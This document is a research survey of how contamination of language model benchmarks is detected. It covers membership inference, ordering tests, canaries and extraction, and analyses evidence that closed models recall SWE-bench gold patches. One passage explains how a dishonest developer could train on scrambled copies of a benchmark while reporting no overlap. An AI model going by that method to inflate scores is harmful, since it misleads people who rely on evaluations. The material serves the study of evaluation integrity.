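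Nobody has settled how to treat some cases that fall between these uses. Yang and colleagues count any rephrased test problem as contamination but leave open what to do about problems that differ only in their numbers. GSM8K has such pairs split between its training and test sets, including two puzzles with the same structure about the ages of a person's relatives. A model can solve the test problem by memorising the pattern, yet be unable to solve a slightly different one.

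A semantic duplicate of a problem in an elementary benchmark like MBPP is weak evidence of leakage, while a near-verbatim restatement of a long contest problem is much stronger evidence. TRACER distinguishes these cases by reporting the categories separately. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend also reporting a control benchmark from the same field on which the model already scores well above chance.

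Yang and colleagues recommend new, one-time tests, such as weekly programming contests. Training data collected before a contest can't contain copies of its problems, but these tests protect less well against equivalent problems, since a new problem may need the same algorithm as older ones in the data.

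## Statistical tests for exposure in models with undisclosed data

When a developer keeps the training data private, a researcher can still examine how the model responds to a test item. Membership inference means deciding from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data (a member) or not (a non-member). Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, tested classifiers, including some trained through commercial services from Google and Amazon, and found that such models can reveal which records they were trained on, but language models are much harder to test.

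### Scoring a text and choosing a threshold

A membership test has two steps. The researcher computes a score for the text, then labels the text a member if the score passes a threshold. The simplest score is the model's loss, which is low when the model gives each token a high probability:

loss = −(1/n) × the sum of log p(token | earlier tokens), over all n tokens

Training lowers a model's loss on its training texts. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) explains that texts with a low loss are therefore more likely, on average, to be in the training set. But simple or repetitive text has a low loss whether or not the model was trained on it. Four other scores are meant to correct for this.

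- Min-K% averages over only the least likely tokens, for example the bottom 20%.
- A reference score subtracts the loss that a second model assigns to the same text. If both models find the text easy, the difference is small.
- A compression score divides the loss by the text's size after compression with the program zlib, because repetitive text compresses well.
- A neighbourhood score subtracts the average loss on slightly altered versions of the text.

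Suppose a line of code has ten tokens. A model that was not trained on the line gives eight of them a probability of 0.9, because they are keywords, punctuation or names from the line above. It gives the other two 0.1 and 0.02, so its average loss per token is 0.71. A model that was trained on the line gives those two tokens 0.5 each and the other eight the same 0.9, so its average loss is 0.22. Min-20% averages the loss over only the two least likely tokens, which gives 3.11 and 0.69, a gap five times as wide.

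Loosening the threshold raises both the true positive rate, which is the share of members that the test labels correctly, and the false positive rate, which is the share of non-members that it wrongly labels as members. Researchers often report the AUC, the area under the curve that plots the first rate against the second. It equals the probability that a random member gets a more member-like score than a random non-member, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

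### Why early successes failed

Several early studies reported AUCs of 0.7 to 0.8 for membership tests on language models. They took members from before the model's training cutoff and non-members from after it. Newer texts mention new events, people and terms, which makes them less predictable for an older model. A test can therefore separate the two groups by date without detecting membership.

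*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri et al., 2024) compares members and non-members from the same sources and period. It uses the Pythia models, trained on the Pile, with members from the Pile's training set and non-members from its test set. It then repeats the Wikipedia test with non-members from August 2023 onwards, more than three years after the newest members. The table gives the AUCs for the largest model (12 billion parameters).

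| Sample | Loss | Min-20% | Reference | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole Pile | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Wikipedia, same period | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Wikipedia, newer non-members | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| GitHub | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| GitHub, non-members with little overlap | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.91 |

On matched Wikipedia articles, the tests did little better than guessing. Most of their apparent success with newer unseen articles came from the difference in date between those articles and the training articles. This difference also makes thresholds unreliable. When Duan and colleagues set a threshold to give a 1% false positive rate on the newer articles, it wrongly flagged 8 to 10% of the unseen articles from the same period as the training articles.

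"Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?" (Duan et al., 2024) suggests two reasons why these attacks perform poorly. First, developers train large models on enormous amounts of text, usually in about one pass, so a single document leaves little trace. In a separate set of models, the attacks' AUC rose steadily with the number of passes over the data. Second, unseen texts contain many phrases that also occur in the training data, which makes them harder to distinguish from texts the model was trained on.

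Small edits to a training text can also cause a membership test to miss it. Duan and colleagues took a set of training texts and replaced one token in each with a random token. The loss test then flagged none of them, even at a threshold that flagged 10% of unseen texts. This is an extreme case, because a random token is more disruptive than a renamed variable. But when they replaced 5% of the tokens with similar words, the test still flagged under 3% of the texts at the same threshold. If a training corpus contains an edited copy of a benchmark item, a membership test on the original may well miss it.

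### Results on code

In the table, GitHub looks like an exception. Duan and colleagues suspect this is because of how they chose non-members. Code is so repetitive that, on average, 77% of the seven-word sequences in the unseen GitHub files also occurred in the training data. To exclude near-copies, they dropped files that shared more than 80% of their 13-word sequences with the training data. For code, this left mostly unusual files, which are hard for any model to predict. A stricter filter made the remaining files even more unusual and raised the best AUC from 0.69 to 0.91, so the tests were probably separating ordinary code from unusual code.

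*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful recent comparison. It tested 18 methods on OLMo 2, whose training data is public, using nine kinds of data, including Python and Java code. It matched members (samples in the training data) and non-members by vocabulary, and where possible by date and quality. As a check, the researchers trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart by their words alone, and its AUC was 0.50, no better than chance.

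The best methods, including the compression score from 2021, had an average AUC of 0.68. The compression score averaged only 0.59 on the four kinds of pre-training data, one of which was code. Curated mathematics, such as GSM8K problems, was considerably easier to detect. Detection improved with model size up to 13 billion parameters, but improved little more at 32 billion. When Shi and colleagues deliberately mismatched members and non-members, the AUCs of methods that need no labelled examples changed by as much as 0.42.

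An AUC of 0.68 is too low for judging whether a model has seen a particular item. If the scores of seen and unseen items follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold with a 5% false positive rate finds about 16% of the seen items. For a model that has seen 50 of a benchmark's 500 items, the test would flag about eight of those 50, along with 22 or 23 of the 450 it has not seen.

*Analyzing Code Provenance in LLMs for Programming Education* (2026) proposes testing whether students' assignments were in a model's training data. It treats low perplexity as the sign of membership, and perplexity rises and falls with the loss. Assignments are a difficult case for such a test because the standard solution to a beginner's exercise is easy to predict, even for a model that wasn't trained on that particular copy.

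To set a threshold, researchers also need code that a model has definitely not seen. Popescu (2025), in *Dataset Development for LLMs4Code*, describes one source, The Heap. It covers 57 programming languages and contains only code under copyleft licences, which require derived works to keep the same terms. Its makers removed code that also appeared in several public training sets, so it is useful for testing models trained on those sets, but it can't establish what a closed model has seen. A copyleft licence doesn't guarantee that a model hasn't seen the code either, since Popescu found strong copyleft code in all six public training sets examined.

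### Stronger tests and larger samples

The weak results could be due to weak tests. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tried one of the strongest known methods, the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA). They trained 128 reference models of the same design as the target, each on a random half of a pool of web text, so about half of the models were trained on any given text. They could then check whether the target's loss on that text was closer to the losses of the models trained on it or to those of the other models.

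For models of 10 million to a billion parameters, trained for one pass on the recommended amount of data, the AUC ranged from 0.55 to 0.70, with no steady trend by size. The AUC rose from 0.62 to 0.74 when a small model made two passes over half the data instead of one pass over all of it. Popular code is repeated many times in public repositories, so it may be easier to detect than these averages suggest. But an outsider can't run this attack on a commercial model, because it requires training many comparable models.

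Pooling many items is more practical than testing them one at a time. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, argue that membership inference works on language models only when applied to many documents together. A difference too slight to be useful for one item can become clear in the average over hundreds. The result applies to the benchmark as a whole and doesn't identify which items the model saw.

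Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, work out how much exposure a pooled test can find. Let e be the difference between the average scores of seen and unseen items, divided by the standard deviation for unseen items. With m items and a 5% false positive rate, the smallest exposed share that a test has an 80% chance of detecting is about

2.49 / (e × √m)

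An AUC of 0.68 corresponds to an e of about 0.66, again assuming bell curves of equal width. At that value, the smallest detectable share of exposed tasks is 17% for SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks, and 29% for HumanEval, which has 164. A pooled test of this strength would need about 1,260 tasks to reliably detect exposure to 10.6% of them, the share of SWE-bench Verified that Zhou and colleagues found in StarCoder's training data.

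These figures are rough. When Shihab and colleagues calculated sample sizes with this formula, the sizes failed in all nine settings that had passed their validity checks. The formula also assumes that the researcher has unseen items matching the benchmark. Pooling makes a poor match more dangerous, because a small difference in date or style also becomes statistically significant when the sample is large enough.

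In a further experiment, Shihab and colleagues added four copies of each of 200 reading-comprehension questions to a small model's training data. Exact copies left the strongest trace, followed by paraphrases and then questions with shuffled words. The apparent trace of answers alone was drift in the baseline. If the same holds for code, a model that saw only a bug's fix would be harder to detect than one that saw the whole benchmark item.

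A pooled test that finds no exposure may have been too weak to detect it, so the result means little unless the researcher also reports how much exposure the test could have detected. Even then, such audits have a poor record. Shihab and colleagues cite an evaluation of 25 models by Zarzecki and colleagues (2026), in which only 201 of 335 audits reached the right verdict.

### The ordering test

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) describes a test that does not need matched non-members. Benchmark makers publish their items in one file in a particular order. If that order carries no information, a model that never saw the file should not systematically give it a higher probability than other orders. A model trained on the file may have learned which item follows which, and would then give the published order a higher probability.

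1. Join the items in their published order and compute the log probability that the model assigns to the whole text.
2. Shuffle the items at random m times and compute the log probability of each shuffled version.
3. Count the shuffles that score higher than the published order, and compute

p = (number of higher-scoring shuffles + 1) / (m + 1)

If a researcher makes 99 shuffles and all score lower than the published order, then p = (0 + 1) / (99 + 1) = 0.01. If the model has never seen the file, each of the 100 orders is equally likely to score highest, so the published order has a 1 in 100 chance of doing so. If four shuffles had scored higher, p would be 0.05.

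With 99 shuffles, p can't be lower than 0.01, and much smaller values would take far more shuffles. Oren and colleagues therefore also split the file into sections, often 50. For each section, they take the log probability of the published order and subtract the average log probability of the shuffled orders. They then use a t-test to check whether the mean difference is above zero.

To measure the test's sensitivity, they trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens that included ten test sets, each appearing between one and 100 times. The test detected all seven sets that appeared at least ten times and none of the three that appeared once. In a second experiment with fewer copies, it began to detect sets at about four copies.

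Oren and colleagues then tested four public models, including LLaMA 2 and Mistral 7B, on eight benchmarks, none of them about code. Most results were not significant. The clearest exception was Mistral on a set of science questions, with a p-value of 0.001. They call this result borderline, and with so many tests it could be due to chance.

The test is valid only if the published order is arbitrary. If a file numbers its problems in sequence or groups its tasks by project, any model would tend to assign a higher probability to the published order than to a shuffled one. The researchers suspected that at least 14 of the MMLU files had an informative order. As a control, they ran the test on BioMedLM, whose training data contained only biomedical literature and so could not have included the benchmarks. They advise benchmark makers to shuffle their files before release and to state that they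 did so.

For benchmarks built from public code, the larger problem is exposure through the source repository. A model may have trained on Django's issues, pull requests and corrected files, which contain the answers to every Django task in SWE-bench. But those pages are scattered through the training data, not arranged in the benchmark's order. Training on them therefore doesn't lead the model to assign a higher probability to the published order, and the ordering test doesn't detect the exposure. Oren and colleagues acknowledge this limit, giving the example of a model trained on the Wikipedia articles that a reading test draws on.

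The ordering test also misses exposure when a training set contains the benchmark's items in a different order. For example, it would probably have missed the questions that Bordt and colleagues scattered through their training data, even though those questions raised the models' scores.

### Why the false positive rate is hard to establish

Zhang, Das and colleagues argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) that no ordinary membership test can prove exposure in a commercial model, however good it becomes. They consider a writer or publisher who wants to convince a judge, but the argument also applies to a researcher who accuses a developer of training on a benchmark.

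Anyone who claims exposure on the basis of a statistical test has to show that the test rarely flags a text when the model has not trained on it. Measuring that rate would require many models trained in the same way on the same data, but without the text. Outsiders have only one model, which may have trained on the text. They don't know its data or training procedure, and they couldn't afford to repeat the training even if they did.

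Researchers estimate a test's false positive rate by measuring how often it flags other texts that the same model has not seen. Zhang and colleagues point out that this differs from the real rate for a given text, which is how often the test would flag that text across models trained without it. Suppose the test flags texts with low loss. If half of all models trained without a certain text would have a low loss on it, and none would have a low loss on any of the comparison texts, the measured false positive rate is zero, but the real rate for that text is 50%.

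Comparison texts written after the training cutoff differ in date from the texts being tested, as the Wikipedia results showed. Texts from just before and just after the cutoff are better matched, but they only allow tests of material from that short period. The stated cutoff may also be wrong, or the developer may have collected that particular source much earlier.

The third choice is an unpublished alternative, such as an early draft of a news article. Drafts may differ in quality from the final version, but the more serious problem is that publication affects other texts. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling chose the name Harry Potter at random from a list that also included Leo Osborne. A model that had never trained on the books would still assign the published version a higher probability, because reviews, encyclopedia articles and fan sites mention Harry Potter.

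Code has the same problem. Suppose a researcher compares a gold patch with other correct patches that nobody published, and the model assigns the gold patch a higher probability. The model may have been trained on the pull request. But if the patch introduced a new function, later code in other projects will call that function by name, and manuals and forum answers will mention it. A model trained only on those texts would also assign the gold patch a higher probability.

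Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence instead.

- **Random canaries.** Before publishing, the owner picks a meaningless string at random from a large set and hides it in the data. If the model later ranks that string among the top k of all N candidates, the false positive rate is at most k/N. With 1,000 candidates, a place in the top ten gives a rate of at most 1%.
- **Watermarks.** The owner uses a random key to favour certain words slightly throughout the text. A model trained on the text picks up some of this preference, and the owner can test for it. This can work even when only 5% of the training text has the watermark.
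- **Extraction.** The owner gets the model to reproduce a long and unpredictable passage from a short prompt. There are so many plausible continuations that a model is very unlikely to hit on the right one by chance.

The first two work because the owner makes a random choice that nothing else in the training data depends on. The ordering test is sound for the same reason if the benchmark's makers randomly shuffled the file before release.

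However, canaries and watermarks have to be in the data before anyone collects it. They can't be added to old copies of HumanEval, or to code that was public for years before it became part of SWE-bench. A canary in a benchmark file also can't detect exposure through the source repositories, which do not contain it. The remaining option for existing code benchmarks is extraction.

Zhang and colleagues set a high standard of proof, suited to a court. They accept membership inference for other purposes, such as narrowing a long list of candidates before a closer check. Researchers could use it this way to pick out suspicious benchmark items, as long as they don't treat the score alone as proof that the model was trained on them.

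### Completing text without having seen it verbatim

A model can reproduce a passage word for word even if that exact passage was never in its training data, which complicates extraction. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) showed this by training models twice.

1. They trained models on 33.6 billion tokens of web text.
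2. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of a training document and checked whether it produced the next 25 exactly. A model with 1.6 billion parameters did so for about 152,000 documents.
3. They deleted those 50-token sequences from the training data wherever they occurred.
4. They trained a new model from scratch on what remained and repeated the check.

The new models still completed up to 40% of the deleted sequences. In every case that Liu and colleagues looked up, the remaining data contained a near-duplicate that the filter had missed because of a small difference. The share fell to about 1% with a much stricter filter, which removed any passage that shared five consecutive tokens with a deleted sequence. Most of the sequences that the models still completed followed an obvious pattern, such as counting in Roman numerals. Liu and colleagues found no case in which a model had produced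 a distinctive passage without a similar source.

They also showed that someone could exploit this. They took recent texts that the models could not have seen, such as a news article, and made up to 2,000 altered copies of each. In one version, they replaced half the tokens with random ones, so no copy shared even a short run of tokens with the original. After fine-tuning on these copies, even a model with half a billion parameters completed the text word for word. Randomly changing the case of letters generally worked too, while cutting the text into short pieces mostly failed. A dishonest developer could train on a benchmark this way and truthfully report no n-gram overlap.

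Word-for-word completion of a distinctive passage is strong evidence that its content was in the training data in some form, but it doesn't identify the document. A model that reproduces a gold patch may have learned it from the pull request, a fork or any later version of the corrected file. The source makes little difference when judging a benchmark score, since any of these would have exposed the model to the solution. It matters more in a dispute over whether a developer used a particular file.

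The passage also has to be hard to guess. *Train Once, Answer All* repeats the check on OLMo 2 and reports that many of the passages the model could complete were software licences and other boilerplate, which a model can learn from any of thousands of files. The lines that a bug fix changes are a better choice if they are long and unusual enough.

A model's failure to recite a text is much weaker evidence about its training data than a successful recitation. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily a text could be extracted and how well their membership test detected it, so either method may detect a text that the other misses.

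### What access each test needs

Most of these tests need token probabilities, so they do not work on closed models that return only written output.

| Test | Needed from the model | Also needed |
|---|---|---|
| Loss, Min-K%, compression | Probability of each token in a supplied text | Matched texts that the model has not seen |
| Reference score | The same | A second model that has not seen the items, plus matched unseen texts |
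| Likelihood ratio attack | Loss on a supplied text | Many comparable models trained with and without the items |
| Ordering test | Log probability of long passages | The benchmark file in an arbitrary published order |
| Canary | Loss on each candidate string | A random string in the data before publication |
| Watermark | Written output | A watermark in the data before publication |
| Extraction | Written output | A long, distinctive passage from the item |

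For such closed models, extraction is the only test in the table that works on existing benchmarks. Researchers have applied it to SWE-bench by prompting models to reproduce gold patches.

*Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) proposes another test that needs only a model's answers. One copy of the model passes a question to a second copy, which answers it. In the clean condition, the first copy passes on the question as completely as it can. In the noisy condition, several copies each delete part of the question, reword the rest and add irrelevant material, and the answering copy works from their combined output. Song and colleagues reason that noise should not improve a score on an uncontaminated benchmark. In a trial with 100 multiple-choice questions, several models scored higher with noise, which the researchers take as a sign that fragments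 of the questions had triggered memories of the benchmark.

A simpler explanation could account for at least part of the gain. The noisy condition gives the second copy several versions of the question, while the clean condition gives it only one, so a detail that one version omits may survive in another. With 100 questions, a difference of a few points could also be due to chance. Running the same procedure on questions written after the model's training cutoff would show how much of the gain appears without exposure.

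## Recall of SWE-bench solutions by closed models

Researchers test closed models for exposure to SWE-bench by asking for details that a model would be unlikely to give without having seen the benchmark, such as the text of a gold patch. The answers bear on whether the model trained on a task or its fix, whether it can recite the fix, and whether its score is higher as a result. Each of these needs its own evidence, because a model can forget a fix it trained on and can recite one that it could have written without having seen it.

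### OpenAI's questioning of three models

In February 2026, OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had helped create. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the reasons, including an experiment in which GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task.

1. GPT-5 received the task's ID, description, gold patch and tests.
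2. Over 15 turns, it tried to draw details of the task out of the other model. It could change the model's standing instructions, the question and the prefill, which is a supplied opening for the model's answer.
3. After each turn, a judge model assessed how much new information about the task the answer contained, and graded the contamination from "none" to "strong".
4. For each strong case, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away. OpenAI's researchers then reviewed the published examples by hand.

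Every model reproduced the gold patch or exact details of the description for some tasks, and OpenAI concludes that all three had trained on at least some of the problems and solutions. It published one strong example per model but no rate, so readers can't tell how many tasks each model recalled. It also gave no results for tasks newer than the models, which would show how often the judges grade a good guess as strong. The closest thing to a control is a run on another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. Strong cases were much rarer there, and no model produced a complete gold patch, but that comparison has no numbers either.

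The three examples are not equally convincing. Gemini 3 Flash received only the ID of a Django task, django-11099, and a request for the task text and patch. It gave the right file and line numbers and made the right change to a pattern that checks usernames (`\Z` instead of `$`, in two places). The change is tiny, but nobody could infer it from an ID, so the model must have learned the connection in training. The ID contains the number of the original pull request, so the model could have learned the connection from either the pull request or the benchmark file.

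Claude Opus 4.5 quoted word for word a two-line comment and the four lines of code below it from the astronomy library Astropy. The passage is too specific to be a guess, but the gold patch deletes those lines, so they were in Astropy's public source code before the fix. Quoting them shows that the model had trained on the old file, not that it had seen the fix. GPT-5's question also already included the information that the fix stopped an automatic conversion, which the deleted lines had performed.

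GPT-5.2 received the ID of another Django task, django-11451, and part of its title, which asks for no database query when the username is missing. The model named the file and the method and wrote a new check that also covers a missing password, which the hint did not mention. OpenAI describes the result as the "exact gold patch". The added lines do match, but they are in a different place. Slightly shortened, the two versions are:

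```python
# Gold patch
def authenticate(self, request, username=None, password=None, **kwargs):
    if username is None:
        username = kwargs.get(UserModel.USERNAME_FIELD)
    if username is None or password is None:
        return
    ...
```

# GPT-5.2
def authenticate(self, request, username=None, password=None, **kwargs):
    if username is None or password is None:
        return
    if username is None:
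        username = kwargs.get(UserModel.USERNAME_FIELD)
    ...
```

Some sites identify users by email address and pass it under another name. The gold patch looks it up before the check, but GPT-5.2's version does not, so it would reject those users. The model had evidently memorized something about the fix, although a programmer who knew Django could have written much of this answer from the hint.

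### Flawed tests and the `edit_only` parameter

OpenAI's other reason for retiring the benchmark was the poor quality of its tests. OpenAI audited the 138 tasks (27.6% of the benchmark) that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of these tasks.

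| Flaw | Share of the 138 tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests accept only one way of implementing the fix | 35.5% | In pylint-4551, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the description does not mention |
| Tests check behaviour that the description leaves out | 18.8% | In sympy-18199, the tests cover three issues and the description covers one |
| Other | 5.1% | – |

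The 59.4% is a share of the tasks the engineers reviewed, which were only those that o3 often failed. It amounts to about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks (16.4%), and there may be more among the tasks they did not review.

These flaws increase the advantage of having seen the solutions in training. A model that has never seen the fix for pylint-4551 can solve the problem correctly and still fail because it chose another name for the function, while a model that remembers the name passes. Once the best models solve nearly all the sound tasks, the flawed tasks account for much of the remaining difference between their scores, so a higher score may reflect better recall rather than better programming.

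OpenAI first suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. Its example is django-14725, where the tests require a new parameter called `edit_only` that the description does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django might have added a parameter of that name around version 4.1 or 4.2, and that the code it had been given was probably older. It then chose to implement the parameter because hidden tests would check the new behaviour. Django did add the parameter in version 4.1.

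This is the clearest published case of recall helping a model pass a test, because the model's reasoning shows it using the information. The model could have known about the parameter without training on the benchmark. Django's release notes describe it, and a programmer who had read them would know about it too. That knowledge was an advantage because the task dates from before the notes were published.

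The one documented case does not explain the other 30. If GPT-5.2 solved all 31 only because of exposure, then exposure would account for 6.2 percentage points of its score. But the model may have solved some of them by a lucky guess, or by working out from the surrounding code what the project's developers would do.

If no model could pass the 82 flawed tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, scored 93.9%, so it must have passed at least 51 of those tasks. It may have recalled the missing details, or many of the flawed tasks may be harder than they should be but not impossible.

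Tests can also be too lenient. Yu, Cao and colleagues, in *SWE-ABS*, wrote stricter tests and ran them on 11,041 patches that the original tests had accepted from the top 30 systems. The stricter tests rejected 2,184 of these (19.78%), and the leading system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. A gold patch reproduced from memory should pass any valid test of the fix, so the rejected patches were probably not reproduced this way. Some of the inflation in SWE-bench scores is therefore unrelated to exposure.

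### Naming the faulty file from the issue alone

The largest set of controlled comparisons is in *The SWE-Bench Illusion* by Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025). They gave ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic the name of a repository and the text of an issue, but no code or file list, and asked which file needed changing. An answer was correct if it exactly matched one of the files in the gold patch.

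About 27% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified mention a file path or an import statement, which can reveal the answer, so Liang and colleagues also reported accuracy excluding those issues. The table gives the range across the ten models, in percent.

| Source of the issues | Issues | All issues | No path or import mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 60–76 | 50–70 |
| Rest of SWE-bench (sample) | 200 | 57–71 | 50–65 |
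| Newer issues, same repositories | 217 | 43–59 | 31–50 |
| Seven other popular repositories | 245 | 46–56 | 31–47 |

The abstract gives the highest score on the other repositories as 53%, but the paper's chart shows 56% for Claude 4 Opus. Scores were lower still on two further sets, but these are poor comparisons because one is in C# and the other has instructions that average only 15 tokens, which give the model little information.

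A model can often name the file without having seen the fix. Anyone who knows Django can tell that an issue about `ModelBackend.authenticate()` concerns `django/contrib/auth/backends.py`, and removing file paths from the text doesn't remove such clues. Models can locate many files with this kind of knowledge, since they found the right file for about half of all issues in the other repositories. *SHERLOC* (2026) reports a similar result for Qwen3-235B, which found 57.86% of the relevant files in SWE-bench Verified from the issue text alone, with all paths masked.

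The comparison within the same repositories is more informative because general knowledge of a project should help with old and new issues alike. Accuracy was 14 to 22 points lower on the newer issues than on SWE-bench Verified, depending on the model. Liang and colleagues attribute this to memorisation of individual tasks. But the project may have moved or renamed files since most of the model's training data appeared, which would make the model's knowledge of the layout less useful for newer issues. Some of the newer issues may also have been in the training data, since they postdate SWE-bench but not necessarily the models' training cutoffs.

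Liang and colleagues also cite higher accuracy on Verified than on the rest of SWE-bench as a sign that models had more exposure to the popular subset. This difference is small, and for issues without file paths, four of the ten models did no better on Verified. The experts who selected the subset also removed issues with vague descriptions, which should make the right file easier to identify.

Recalling the file may not raise the score much, because the model can search the repository in a normal SWE-bench run. When the Qwen model in *SHERLOC* had its search tools, masking the paths in the issues only slightly lowered the share of files it found, from 81.27% to 79.96%.

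Models search very little on this benchmark. According to *RepoMirage* (2026), GPT-5 looked at only one file in 53.8% of the tasks it solved. This would be consistent with GPT-5 recalling which file to open, but more than 80% of the tasks change only one file, and a keyword from the issue may be enough to find it.

### Reproducing the fixed code

Naming a file does not show that a model knows the fix, so Liang and colleagues ran two experiments on the code itself. In one, they deleted the functions that the gold patch changes and gave the model the issue, the rest of the file and the names of the missing functions. They then measured the share of five-token sequences in the model's version that also occurred in the developers' version. Claude 4 Opus had the highest overlap, and its results followed the same pattern as its results for file paths.

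| Source of the issues | Overlap, Claude 4 Opus | Overlap, o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 34.9% | 3.6% |
| Rest of SWE-bench (sample) | 28.7% | 3.6% |
| Newer issues, same repositories | 18.2% | 2.1% |
| Seven other popular repositories | 13.9% | 2.5% |

A fix often changes only a few lines of a function, and the other lines were public long before the fix. High overlap may therefore come from recalling the old function. To check this, Liang and colleagues compared each answer with the function before and after the fix. On SWE-bench Verified, the Claude models' answers were a few points closer to the fixed version, while on newer issues most models' answers were closer to the faulty one. This suggests that the models had seen some of the fixes. However, the prompt also asked them to resolve the issue, and a model that fixes more of the older problems will produce code closer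 to the fixed version even if it doesn't recall the fix.

In the other experiment, the model had to continue the code given only the lines before each change. A task counted as compromised if the model reproduced at least one of the changed passages exactly. The share of compromised tasks ranged from 11.7% for o3-mini to 31.6% for Claude 4 Opus. The prompts contained no description of the bug, so the models could not deduce the fix. But a changed passage can be a single line that follows naturally from the code above it, and a patch with several passages gives the model several chances to match one. Liang and colleagues ran this experiment only on SWE-bench Verified, so it is unknown how many matches would occur by chance on unseen tasks.

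### Staged hints and repeated attempts

*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a recall rate for the whole benchmark. Human experts split each issue into pieces, ordered from general to specific, and revealed them to the model in rounds, starting with the task's ID and a few pieces. After each round, they checked whether the model had produced anything about the task that the prompt did not yet contain. They sorted the results into no recall and recall of the affected files or functions, the logic of the repair, or the actual patch or tests. For each model, the experts found what they considered clear evidence of leakage on more than 65% of the tasks, and recall of part of the patch or tests on more than 18%.

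The 65% includes tasks where a model only named the right file or function, which models can often do for issues from other repositories. The 18% is better evidence of recall, because patch text is harder to guess. But by the later rounds the model has seen most of the issue, and the fix can sometimes be inferred from that. Chen and colleagues report no results of this procedure on tasks newer than the models, so we can't tell how much of either figure is informed guessing.

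Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Verification*, looked for recall without asking for it. The method has a model solve the same task in several separate sessions and compares the answers. Song reasons that a memorised answer will come out the same each time, while an answer that the model works out will vary, even at a temperature of 0, because of small irregularities in how the hardware processes requests. A contamination score combines three measures:

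score = 0.5 × similarity to the gold patch + 0.3 × similarity between the answers + 0.2 × (1 − the spread in similarity to the gold patch)

Song ran Claude Opus 4.6 five times on each of nine tasks, giving it the issue text but no access to the repository. On each of the two Django tasks in OpenAI's examples, the model produced the same patch all five times, in under six seconds per run and without preliminary analysis. These patches closely matched the gold patches, and all ten applied cleanly and passed the tests. A patch applies only if the surrounding lines it includes match the file, so the model must have memorized that code.

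The model may not have known the fixes beforehand. If Gemini recalled django-11099 correctly, the issue gives the corrected pattern, so any competent model would give the same short answer every time. The method cannot distinguish a recalled fix from an easy one. That would require a control group of simple new tasks with one obvious solution, but Song chose control tasks that most systems fail.

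The reported "perfect separation" between contaminated and genuine answers (p ≈ 0.012) is also circular. The contaminated group consists of the three tasks that scored above 0.6, so they were bound to score higher than the rest. One of the three, from Astropy, had no earlier sign of contamination. The model produced nearly the same patch for it each time, but the patch did not resemble the gold one.

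In OpenAI's experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 quoted the old code for an Astropy task exactly. Opus 4.6 gave five different patches for the same task, and none passed the tests. Song treats the earlier label as a false positive for the newer model. The two models may have memorised different things, but the result also fits Opus 4.5 having quoted code from before the fix, since a model can recite a file without being able to repair it.

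### What happens to scores when the names change

To test whether familiarity raises scores, Chen and colleagues disguised the repositories and ran the benchmark again. They made four kinds of changes:

- They reworded the issue.
- They renamed the project's files, functions and classes consistently, so that Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`.
- They changed the order of functions within the files that needed fixing.
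- They rewrote the code near the bug without changing what it did.

Every version kept the same bug and used the original tests to check whether a fix worked. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved in a single run.

| Model | Original | Reworded issue | New names | New order | Rewritten code | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6 | 44.6 | 37.2 | 43.0 | 43.4 | 36.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8 | 46.8 | 40.4 | 43.4 | 44.6 | 35.6 |
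| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8 | 70.8 | 66.8 | 72.0 | 70.0 | 66.8 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7 | – | – | – | – | 42.3 |

Rewording the issue made almost no difference, so the models were not relying on its exact text. New names lowered scores by 6 to 7 points. Gemini had the largest overall drop, 14.4 points, but it ran only on the 300 tasks with the strongest evidence of leakage, so its result is not comparable with the others.

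New names might make a repository harder to work with even if the model has never seen it. For example, `Ledger` is a worse name than `Query` for code that queries a database. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks from after the model's release. It solved 17.27% of them both with and without the changes, which they take as proof that the changes do not make tasks harder.

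Disguising familiar names cut GPT-5.4-mini's score on SWE-bench Verified by about a quarter. The sample of new tasks is too small to show whether the score fell by a similar share there. A quarter of the model's 17.27% score on those tasks is about four points, while the margin of error on the difference is about ten points if the two scores are treated as independent. The number of actions the model took per task is better evidence. The disguise increased the average by 76% on SWE-bench Verified, from 11.3 to 19.8, but by only 8% on the new tasks, from 15.8 to 17.1. The familiar names had apparently let the model take shortcuts on SWE-bench that it could not take on the new tasks.

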